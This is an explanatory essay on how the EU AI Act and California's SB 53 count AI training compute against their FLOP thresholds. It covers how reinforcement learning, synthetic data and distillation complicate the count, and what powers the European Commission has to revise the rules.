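# How laws revise their rules for counting AI training compute

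## What compute-counting rules contain and which parts can become outdated

Several laws attach extra duties to an AI model once its developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets that number at 10^25. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets it at 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Training practice has kept changing since lawmakers chose these figures, so each law needs a way to revise its rule. Some of the available methods are quick but have less force than the slower, binding ones.

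A model of the kind these laws address is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and nudges the parameters to shrink the error. Every pass takes a great many multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole of training is the model's training compute. (Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second. That is a speed; the laws set a count.)

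Nobody tallies the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do it. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model and four to work out the corrections on the way back. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other way starts from the hardware:

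C = N × L × H × U

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half their peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to reach the EU's threshold and nearly eight months to reach California's.

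Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and training compute is an indirect measure of that. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with better text prediction. Timing matters at least as much. A developer has to allocate chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take before there is a model to test. The AI Act relies on this in *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains that developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, could check the figure without seeing the model's inner workings, and that because compute costs money, the burden stays on well-funded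 developers.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one, because compute is a further step removed from risk. It recommends using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny and not basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. The EU and California laws are both consistent with this advice. Exceeding the compute threshold brings duties to assess and report, but neither law forbids a model for exceeding it.

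### The European and Californian definitions

The EU's AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate category, for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that test is hard to apply to a model still in training, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also place a model in the category by individual decision, even if it falls below the threshold.

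The count depends heavily on the meaning of "cumulative", which the article doesn't define. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that the total includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run on bulk data. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, and fine-tuning is later training on smaller, selected datasets.

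A provider whose model falls in the category must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for breaching these duties, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

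AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model, trained on broad data for general use, whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The definition contains no rebuttable presumption. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. A developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing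 catastrophic risks.

The Californian threshold is ten times the European one, and Meta's Llama 3 405B falls between them, with pre-training compute that Erben and colleagues estimate at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The texts also list different activities. Only California's mentions reinforcement learning, and only the European recital mentions synthetic data generation. Either text could still cover the activity it omits, because the recital's list is illustrative and California's ends with a catch-all. But a developer that generates its training data with another model would have to argue from general wording in California, while the European text lists that activity explicitly.

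### Four parts of a counting rule

Both rules set a numerical threshold, list the activities that count towards it and specify how to measure compute. They also rest on the decision to use compute as the test at all. Any of these four parts can become outdated while the others still work.

The threshold number is the most visible of the four parts. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that once covered only a few models soon also covers cheaper rivals to their successors. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026)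 reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

An outdated threshold can be too low or too high, depending on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to watch the frontier, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. Erben and colleagues recommend watching the frontier, with a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability becomes harder to track as algorithms improve. The legal texts are also closer to this aim. The European Commission does not read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, and the California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models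 at the frontier of development.

The list of activities can become outdated because developers move compute from one stage of training to another. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, so a list that left out fine-tuning would have missed very little. But about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, went into the stages after pre-training, largely reinforcement learning. A list confined to pre-training would leave that out. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have predicted this change a year earlier.

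Estimates of training compute have never been very exact. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the hardware method and the parameter method differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A training run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could therefore come out at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, which would move the same model from below the European threshold to above it. A change in model design can make the error much larger. The formula 6 × P × D assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of them, and if it uses a tenth for any given token, putting the full number into the formula overstates the compute roughly tenfold. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and SB 53 prescribes no method.

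The choice of compute as the test can also become outdated, and a new figure or a longer list would not fix that. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question, which makes them more capable without adding to their training compute. Better training methods have also improved small models. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute than its original training used. This evidence is limited because small models trained this way seem to lack the breadth of larger ones. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but they also find that the link between pre-training compute and capability is weakening. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate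 models individually. But under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, no matter how capable it is.

The four parts also interact. If a developer spends a fifth of its compute on an activity the rule leaves out, counting that activity raises the model's total by a quarter, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by a fifth. An authority that cannot change the threshold itself can therefore still shift the effective threshold somewhat by revising how compute is counted.

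### The instruments that can change each part

A legislature can change all four parts by statute, but a statute is the hardest instrument to use. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that legislation has more veto points than agency rulemaking, the procedure by which an American agency adopts a binding regulation. Agencies can also update their definitions faster and usually know the subject better. The advantages of a statute are that it has democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court.

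The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but in the EU that word covers laws adopted by the Parliament and the Council, so the Act is comparable to an American statute. The closest EU equivalent of an American agency regulation is the delegated act, which LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes as a means for the Commission to amend or add non-essential elements of a law. Guidelines rank below both statutes and delegated acts, and in them an authority publishes its interpretation of the law without changing it.

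| Instrument | Who adopts it | Does it bind developers? | Parts it can typically reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | In the EU, the Parliament and the Council; in California, the Legislature, subject to the governor's veto | Yes | All four |
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time | Yes | The number, and extra indicators of capability alongside compute; its reach over activities and method depends on how one reads the power |
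| Agency regulation (US) | An agency to which a statute gives the power | Yes | Whatever the statute hands over, which may be the number alone |
| Guidelines | The authority that applies the law | No | The reading of the list of activities, and the method; not the number |

How much of a compute-counting rule an American agency can change varies widely. *Legal Considerations* compares SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. SB 1047 would have let an agency set only the numerical thresholds in the definition. The executive order directed the Department of Commerce to define the whole "set of technical conditions" for reporting, which could have included a new counting method or a test other than compute. Even an agency with broad power can fill in a statutory definition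 by regulation but generally cannot override it.

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they have practical force because the Commission states that it will base its enforcement of the AI Act on the interpretation they contain. A provider that counts compute differently risks an investigation and has to persuade a court that the Commission is wrong. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines when practice or technology changes.

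The EU spreads its counting rule over several levels. The number is in an article that a delegated act can amend, the examples of countable activities are in a recital, and the detailed list and estimation methods are in guidelines. California put both its number and its list of activities in the statute. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to either, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but only a new statute can make those changes.

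## How reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation upset a compute count

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay by Somala, Ho and Krier. A developer could closely estimate the total by applying the formula 6 × P × D to its pre-training run alone. This no longer works for many newer models, because developers have moved compute into other kinds of work, and it is not always clear whether the law counts that compute.

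### Where the operations go

Pre-training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token).

In reinforcement learning, the model first attempts a task. The text it generates is called a rollout, and generating it takes about 2 × N operations per token because it needs only forward passes. If the task is a maths problem with a known answer, or a program that must pass a set of tests, ordinary software can then score the rollout with almost no compute. For tasks without such a check, developers often train a separate reward model to score the rollouts. Running the reward model on each rollout takes two operations per token for each of its own parameters. Finally, the developer updates the main model on selected rollouts, which takes 6 × N operations per token, as in pre-training.

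The split of compute between generating training data and updating the model's weights varies enormously. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that the search behind each training move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count limited to weight updates would have included roughly 0.2% of the total. Other kinds of post-training (the stages after pre-training) add very little compute. One stage of training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000 of the compute already used to train the model.

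Synthetic data works similarly, except that the model generating the text may not be the one being trained. Suppose a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters generates 10^12 tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of 10^11 parameters on the remaining 10^11 tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. In their essay, Somala, Ho and Krier estimate that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o came to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, and they call phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

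In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Often the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, not just from finished text. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to obtain its outputs, and to train the student.

After release, generating an answer takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, a trivial amount compared with a training run.

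### A worked count

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of rollouts, and the developer updates the weights on 10^12 of them. Software scores the rollouts, so scoring uses almost no compute.

| Step | Tokens | Operations per active parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
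| Pre-training | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Writing rollouts | 5 × 10^12 | 2 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Updating on the chosen rollouts | 1 × 10^12 | 6 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Total with rollouts | | | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Total without rollouts | | | 9.6 × 10^24 |

The model passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, only if the rollouts are counted. If the model had used ten times the compute, the same choice would decide whether it is a frontier model in California.

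The result depends mostly on whether the law counts the rollouts that the developer discarded. If it counted only the generation of the 10^12 tokens used in updates, generation would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.8 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. A reward model as large as the main model would add another 10^24 FLOP if it scored every rollout.

Marginal cases like this exist under any threshold, and a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is not meaningfully safer than one trained with 1.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues use that reasoning to propose that developers be allowed to leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks for them, because estimates are uncertain by about that much. In the worked example, all of the reinforcement learning comes to 15% of the total, so it could be left out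 under a rule designed to include it. That is tolerable while reinforcement learning is small. If the developer does ten times as much of it, the rollouts take 10^25 FLOP and the updates 6 × 10^24, which brings the total to 2.5 × 10^25, while a count of pre-training alone would still be 9 × 10^24.

The measurement method can also determine by accident what gets counted. A developer that uses the hardware method will normally count the rollouts along with everything else that ran on its own machines. Erben and colleagues note that the resulting total cannot be broken down by technique afterwards. A developer that calculates compute from parameters and tokens has to decide which tokens to include.

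The hardware method needs a separate utilisation rate for each stage. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, and their appendix gives an even lower range of 1–10%. Reinforcement learning has lower rates because the model has to generate text, which uses chips less fully than training does. If a developer assumed 30% throughout and the reinforcement learning stage ran at 10%, it would overstate the compute for that stage threefold.

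### How far the legal wording reaches

Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, whether an activity's compute counts depends on the activity's purpose. California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, counts compute from the model's original training run and later modifications. The table applies both rules to the activities described above.

| Activity | EU (Article 51 and recital 111) | California (SB 53) |
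|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts used for updates | Open, but probably counts | Almost certainly counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Writing rollouts later discarded | Open, but probably counts | Open, but probably counts |
| Running a reward model | Open, but probably counts | Open, but probably counts |
| Training a reward model | Open | Open |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts: the recital names it | Open |
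| Running a teacher for its outputs | Open, but probably counts | Open |
| Training the teacher | Open, with a weak case for counting | Open, with a weak case for counting |
| Answering queries after release | Does not count | Does not count |

California's wording is more direct on rollouts. The statute includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which requires sampled attempts to score. This weakens the argument a developer could make that sampling is excluded because only weight updates modify a model. The phrase also clearly covers running a reward model. It is less clear whether it covers training that model beforehand, since it is a separate model with its own training run.

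Under the European test, the case for counting a failed rollout is as strong as the case for counting a successful one, because the developer generated both to improve the model and could not have known in advance which would be useful. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the same reasoning to private synthetic data and count discarded samples, but they exclude the training of reward models and teachers. They do not explicitly mention rollouts or the running of reward models.

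Synthetic data is the clearest item in the European text and one of the hardest to measure. A developer may generate ten candidates or a hundred before keeping the best one, and the larger batch takes ten times the compute to produce one sample. If the candidates come from another company's model, available only through a paid interface, the developer does not know N, the model's parameter count. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset that drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Counting by purpose also brings in unfamiliar activities. The essay by Somala, Ho and Krier describes how the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria. That work was plainly meant to improve the model, but "data" is an awkward name for it.

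Erben and colleagues would instead count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts would count because the model's current abilities shape them and they lose much of their value for training anything else. Reusable synthetic data would not, because they see it as similar to human-written text, whose production nobody counts. This test is workable and would spare developers the hardest estimates, but recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues accept that this conflicts with their approach.

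SB 53 does not specify whether a company that further trains another company's model must count the original compute when determining whether it is a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model includes compute from the original run, so extra reinforcement learning could take an existing model past 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier developer, however, refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If that means only the company's own compute, a company could produce a frontier model by adding a modest amount of training to an existing one, without taking on a frontier developer's duties under the Act.

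### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

There is little public evidence on the actual split. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information on its training methods or compute allocation. The figures for other companies are outsiders' estimates.

In their essay, Somala, Ho and Krier estimate that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute that pre-trained GPT-4o. This is a best guess that assumes o1 started from GPT-4o, which they consider likely but not certain. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone after pre-training, they put the figure at one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. That is one-sixth of the compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning combined, close to the 15% in the worked example.

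Both models date from late 2024 and early 2025, when this stage was growing quickly. Somala, Ho and Krier report that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A stage that starts with 10% of pre-training compute needs only one tenfold increase to match it. That growth would have to slow soon afterwards, because reinforcement learning would then make up a large share of training compute and could grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips.

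Industry reporting points in the same direction but gives no reliable percentage for the leading laboratories. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pre-training. Seven months later, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that more reinforcement learning compute was producing major capability gains and that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling it.

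There is one reported case of a model using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog article, reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, disclosed this about its Composer 1.5 model. The article also asserts that frontier laboratories in general now do the same, but a single specialised coding model does not establish this. The best-supported estimates of reinforcement learning's share of compute in the leading reasoning models still range from under 10% to about a sixth, and they date from the start of the period. The shares in late 2026 are probably higher, but by how much is a guess.

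Money and chip-hours are poor substitutes for a count of operations here, because chips can run at different fractions of their peak speed in pre-training and reinforcement learning. If a company devoted equal chip-hours to each, and its chips ran at 30% of peak in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would take half the budget but account for a quarter of the FLOP. A law that counted all research compute would also produce totals several times larger than one that counted only the run behind a particular model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released.

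A FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve a model more than a FLOP of pre-training, so it is unclear whether a law should count them equally. At its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Somala, Ho and Krier argue that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. However, part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, not from its training. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during its reinforcement learning.

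The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the same stage. On long tasks, a model may write more than a million tokens and receive only one signal of success or failure, which carries at most one bit of information. In pre-training, it can learn something from every token. The article concludes that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP. The two findings can both be true. A bit about whether a long chain of reasoning worked may improve a model far more than a bit about the next word in a web page, and the early gains from small amounts of compute may not continue as tasks get longer. Nobody knows how much a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds to a model's ability compared with a FLOP of pre-training. The laws add the stages together at equal weight,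 which is simple and easy to check, but models with the same total can have quite different abilities.

### Caputo's case against rules built on pre-training

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these changes threaten the basis for rules aimed at very large training runs, as well as the accuracy of the compute total. Such rules suited regulators because pre-training was predictable. Scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link compute and data to performance, gave a rough idea of what a planned run would produce. The necessary chips were also scarce, so only a few rich companies could attempt such a run, and regulators could watch those companies and leave everyone else alone.

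Caputo then considers the possibility that pre-training could stop producing large gains, since high-quality text is finite. The essay cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which leading models had used around 15 trillion, and press reports that companies were already disappointed with their latest large runs. If returns fall, the leading companies would stall at a ceiling that Caputo calls the "pretraining frontier", demand for training chips would ease, and more companies would catch up. Further progress would come from reasoning methods and new ideas, which are harder to observe from outside. Caputo thinks the EU threshold would then miss the real source of capability, unless someone stretched the phrase about cumulative compute "quite far".

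This argument is weakest in its reading of the law. Caputo writes that the AI Act "seems" to count only compute from pre-training, but recital 111 already listed fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and it can easily be read to include reinforcement learning. The premise about pre-training was also uncertain, as Caputo acknowledges, and in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel were still describing improvements in pre-training.

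Caputo's essay contains much of a more basic reply. Companies that run short of one kind of scaling look for another, because scaling rewards whoever has the most chips. They can use compute to generate synthetic training data or to produce rollouts for large-scale reinforcement learning. Someone still has to pay for the machines and run them before release, so a law can include those operations in its total. Kourabi and Patel's account of laboratories racing to expand reinforcement learning is more consistent with this than with a future in which compute hardly matters.

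Caputo's warning therefore applies fully to a rule that counts only pre-training, and partly to one that also counts reinforcement learning. A law can include rollouts, discarded samples, scoring and privately generated data by listing them among the activities that count. Where outside models make exact figures impossible, it can prescribe an assumption for everyone to use. But a better list would still give every FLOP the same weight. If reinforcement learning delivers more capability per FLOP, a company can pre-train a smaller model, add some reinforcement learning and match the ability of a model above the threshold while staying below it. Lowering the threshold would catch that model along with many weaker ones. Somala, Ho and Krier doubt that new numbers alone would be enough while researchers understand so little about how much each method contributes.

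### Distillation and compute at query time

Distillation is harder to handle, because much of what the student model gains comes from another model's training. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. A student with 10^11 active parameters then learns from the teacher's outputs on 10^13 tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens takes more, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the teacher is ten times larger.

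The total depends heavily on what is counted. Counting only the student's training gives 6 × 10^24 operations, below both legal thresholds. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs gives 2.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Adding the teacher's own training gives about 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the Californian threshold too.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs is a reasonable repair, and Erben and colleagues recommend it where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities during training. It works less well when the student learns from a moderate amount of text. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Claude's size is not public, but if it had a trillion active parameters and each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, generating them all would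 take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under 3% of the EU threshold. Including the exchanges would therefore add little to the count, even though they might be very valuable to a competitor.

The remaining option, including the teacher's training compute, would overcount. Every student of a frontier teacher would start above the threshold, even a tiny model that can do little more than sort emails. A single training run would appear in the totals of dozens of models. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert an outside model's contribution into a share of that model's compute. The purpose test in recital 111 might justify including a teacher that a company built solely to produce a student. But many teachers are products in their own right, and a student's developer may not have access to the compute figures for someone else's teacher.

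*AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Maldonado, reports that New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, at first covered distilled models explicitly. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language. A statute can cover distilled models by naming them, without counting the teacher's compute as theirs, but it then regulates them because of the model they came from rather than the compute they used. Leaving them out matters because distillation can preserve most of a teacher's performance with little compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to the essay by Somala, Ho and Krier. Meta later used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models.

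Neither law counts compute used at query time. Recital 111 stops at deployment, and SB 53 refers to the computing power used to train the model. The wording would be easy to change, but it would be hard to choose which number to count. The amount depends on how long each user lets the model run, so one model would have many totals, and none would exist when the developer has to find out which duties apply. Tools add to the difficulty because they can improve a model's performance without any extra training compute. Somala, Ho and Krier show that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools than without them.

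Caputo proposes counting all compute, in both development and use. Cloud companies would track large uses of query-time compute and report any that exceeded a level set above the model's own training compute, unless the customer was trusted. This might catch someone running a model at enormous scale on a single dangerous problem. It would also require cloud companies to learn what their customers were doing, and Caputo concedes that it might fail technically if dangerous results did not need unusual amounts of compute. Erben and colleagues would leave query-time compute out of a threshold aimed at developers, because it is used downstream. They would count it when it is part of training, as when a developer has a model reason at length about a problem and then trains on the answer.

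## The European Commission's delegated powers over thresholds and measurement methods

The AI Act gives the European Commission four powers to adopt delegated acts related to training compute. Article 51(3) covers the thresholds for the systemic-risk category, and Article 52(4) covers the criteria for putting an individual model into it. Article 53(5) covers methods of measurement and calculation, and Article 53(6) covers the documents in which providers record the results. None of them mentions the list of activities that count as training, which is the part of the rule that reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation have made hardest to apply. The Commission may still be able to change that list, depending on how one reads Articles 51(3) and 53(5).

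### What each power covers

Under Article 51(3), as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technological changes, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, leave the thresholds behind the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while hardware that makes large training runs cheaper is a reason to raise it. The Commission decides whether to raise or lower it.

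The plural "thresholds" is puzzling because only paragraph 2 contains a number, while paragraph 1 contains the capability test and the Commission's power to designate individual models. The drafters probably thought of the capability test as a threshold too. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, refers to an "applicable threshold for high-impact capabilities" and separately to a threshold of floating-point operations. If that reading is right, the Commission could set a benchmark score above which a model meets the capability test whatever its compute. Under Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

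The European Commission interprets this power fairly broadly. In a set of questions and answers on general-purpose models, it explains that it may change the threshold's value or add further thresholds. A further threshold could catch developers who pre-train a small model and then do a great deal of reinforcement learning on it. The Commission might, for instance, extend the presumption to any model with more than 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. But it would still have to define which compute counts. In the previous section's worked example, reinforcement learning took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP with rollouts and 6 × 10^23 without them, so whether the model exceeded the new threshold would again depend on whether rollouts count.

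A delegated act under Article 51(3) can change only how models enter the systemic-risk category. It cannot change the duties that follow, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, or the definition of high-impact capabilities. If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26, Meta's Llama 3 405B would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it could still belong to the category if evaluations showed that it had them or if the Commission designated it.

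Article 52(4) concerns those individual designations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII. It may amend that annex by "specifying and updating the criteria", and it does not have to meet any condition, such as pointing to a technological development, before using this power.

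The annex treats compute more loosely than Article 51 does. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the amount of training compute, which the Commission may measure in FLOP or infer from estimated cost, training time or energy use. Under Article 52(4), the Commission could specify how to weigh reinforcement learning, or treat a frontier teacher behind a distilled model as evidence of the "quality" of the training data. That would help with distillation, where a count of the student's own operations leaves out the compute used for the teacher. "Specifying and updating" clearly covers making a criterion more precise or replacing an outdated one. It is less clear that it covers adding a criterion on a wholly new subject, and using it to abolish the list would be a stretch. The criteria only guide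 decisions about particular models, so no amendment to Annex XIII could automatically put every model with a certain feature into the category.

The measurement power in Article 53(5) has a different stated aim, which is to help providers of general-purpose models comply with Annex XI. These providers must keep technical documentation containing at least the information in that annex, and give it to the authorities on request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 2(d) of the annex covers training time and the computational resources used to train the model, such as the number of floating-point operations. Point 2(e) covers energy consumption, which a provider may estimate from its computational resources if the true figure is unknown. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the Commission may "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" so that the documentation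 is comparable and verifiable. This power does not depend on technological developments, and the Commission has no deadline for using it.

Unlike guidelines, a measure under Article 53(5) would bind providers, and it could settle many of the technical choices that now produce different totals for the same model. It could require providers to use active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, set separate chip-utilisation rates for pre-training and reinforcement learning, or prescribe an assumed size for a closed model whose outputs a provider has bought. It could also prescribe either the hardware method or the parameter method.

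However, providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep this documentation unless their model is in the systemic-risk category. An open-source developer whose compute total is close to 10^25 would therefore be bound by the prescribed method only after its model was in that category, even though it needs a method to determine whether the model belongs there.

Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI and Annex XII, which lists what providers must tell companies that build products on their models, in light of "evolving technological developments". The Commission could use this power to require providers to report compute separately for pre-training, rollouts, scoring and synthetic data. It can't use the power to change which models fall in the systemic-risk category, but the figures would give it evidence it now mostly lacks. Without them, it is hard to know whether a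 new threshold should be 5 × 10^25 or 10^26, or whether reinforcement learning needs its own threshold.

### Whether a delegated act can redefine training compute

Neither Article 51(3) nor Article 53(5) clearly authorises the Commission to make a binding rule that rollouts count towards the 10^25 threshold even if the developer discards them. Article 51(3) concerns thresholds, while Article 53(5) concerns measurement methods for the purpose of documentation.

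Article 51(3) arguably lets the Commission change what counts as training compute as well as the number. The number 10^25 means nothing without the quantity it limits, so the threshold in paragraph 2 can be read as the whole condition, a cumulative amount of training compute greater than 10^25 FLOP. The power is meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and a new number alone won't do that if developers move their work into a stage whose legal status is unclear. The Commission may also plainly halve the threshold, which would bring in more models than counting discarded rollouts would, so it would be odd if it could not make the smaller change.

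Recital 111 is the main obstacle to reading the power to change the threshold as a power to change how computation is counted. It first explains what the cumulative amount of computation includes, then calls for "an initial threshold of floating point operations" and states that "this threshold should be adjusted over time". Read in that order, the threshold is the number, and the legislature did not make the count adjustable. Article 53(5) supports this reading, because there the legislature did delegate power over calculation methods, for a stated and limited purpose. The argument that the greater power to change the number includes a lesser power to redefine the count is also weaker than it looks. A new definition affects developers who use a particular technique, whereas a lower number applies to every developer alike, so a legislature might well want to keep decisions about definitions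 for itself.

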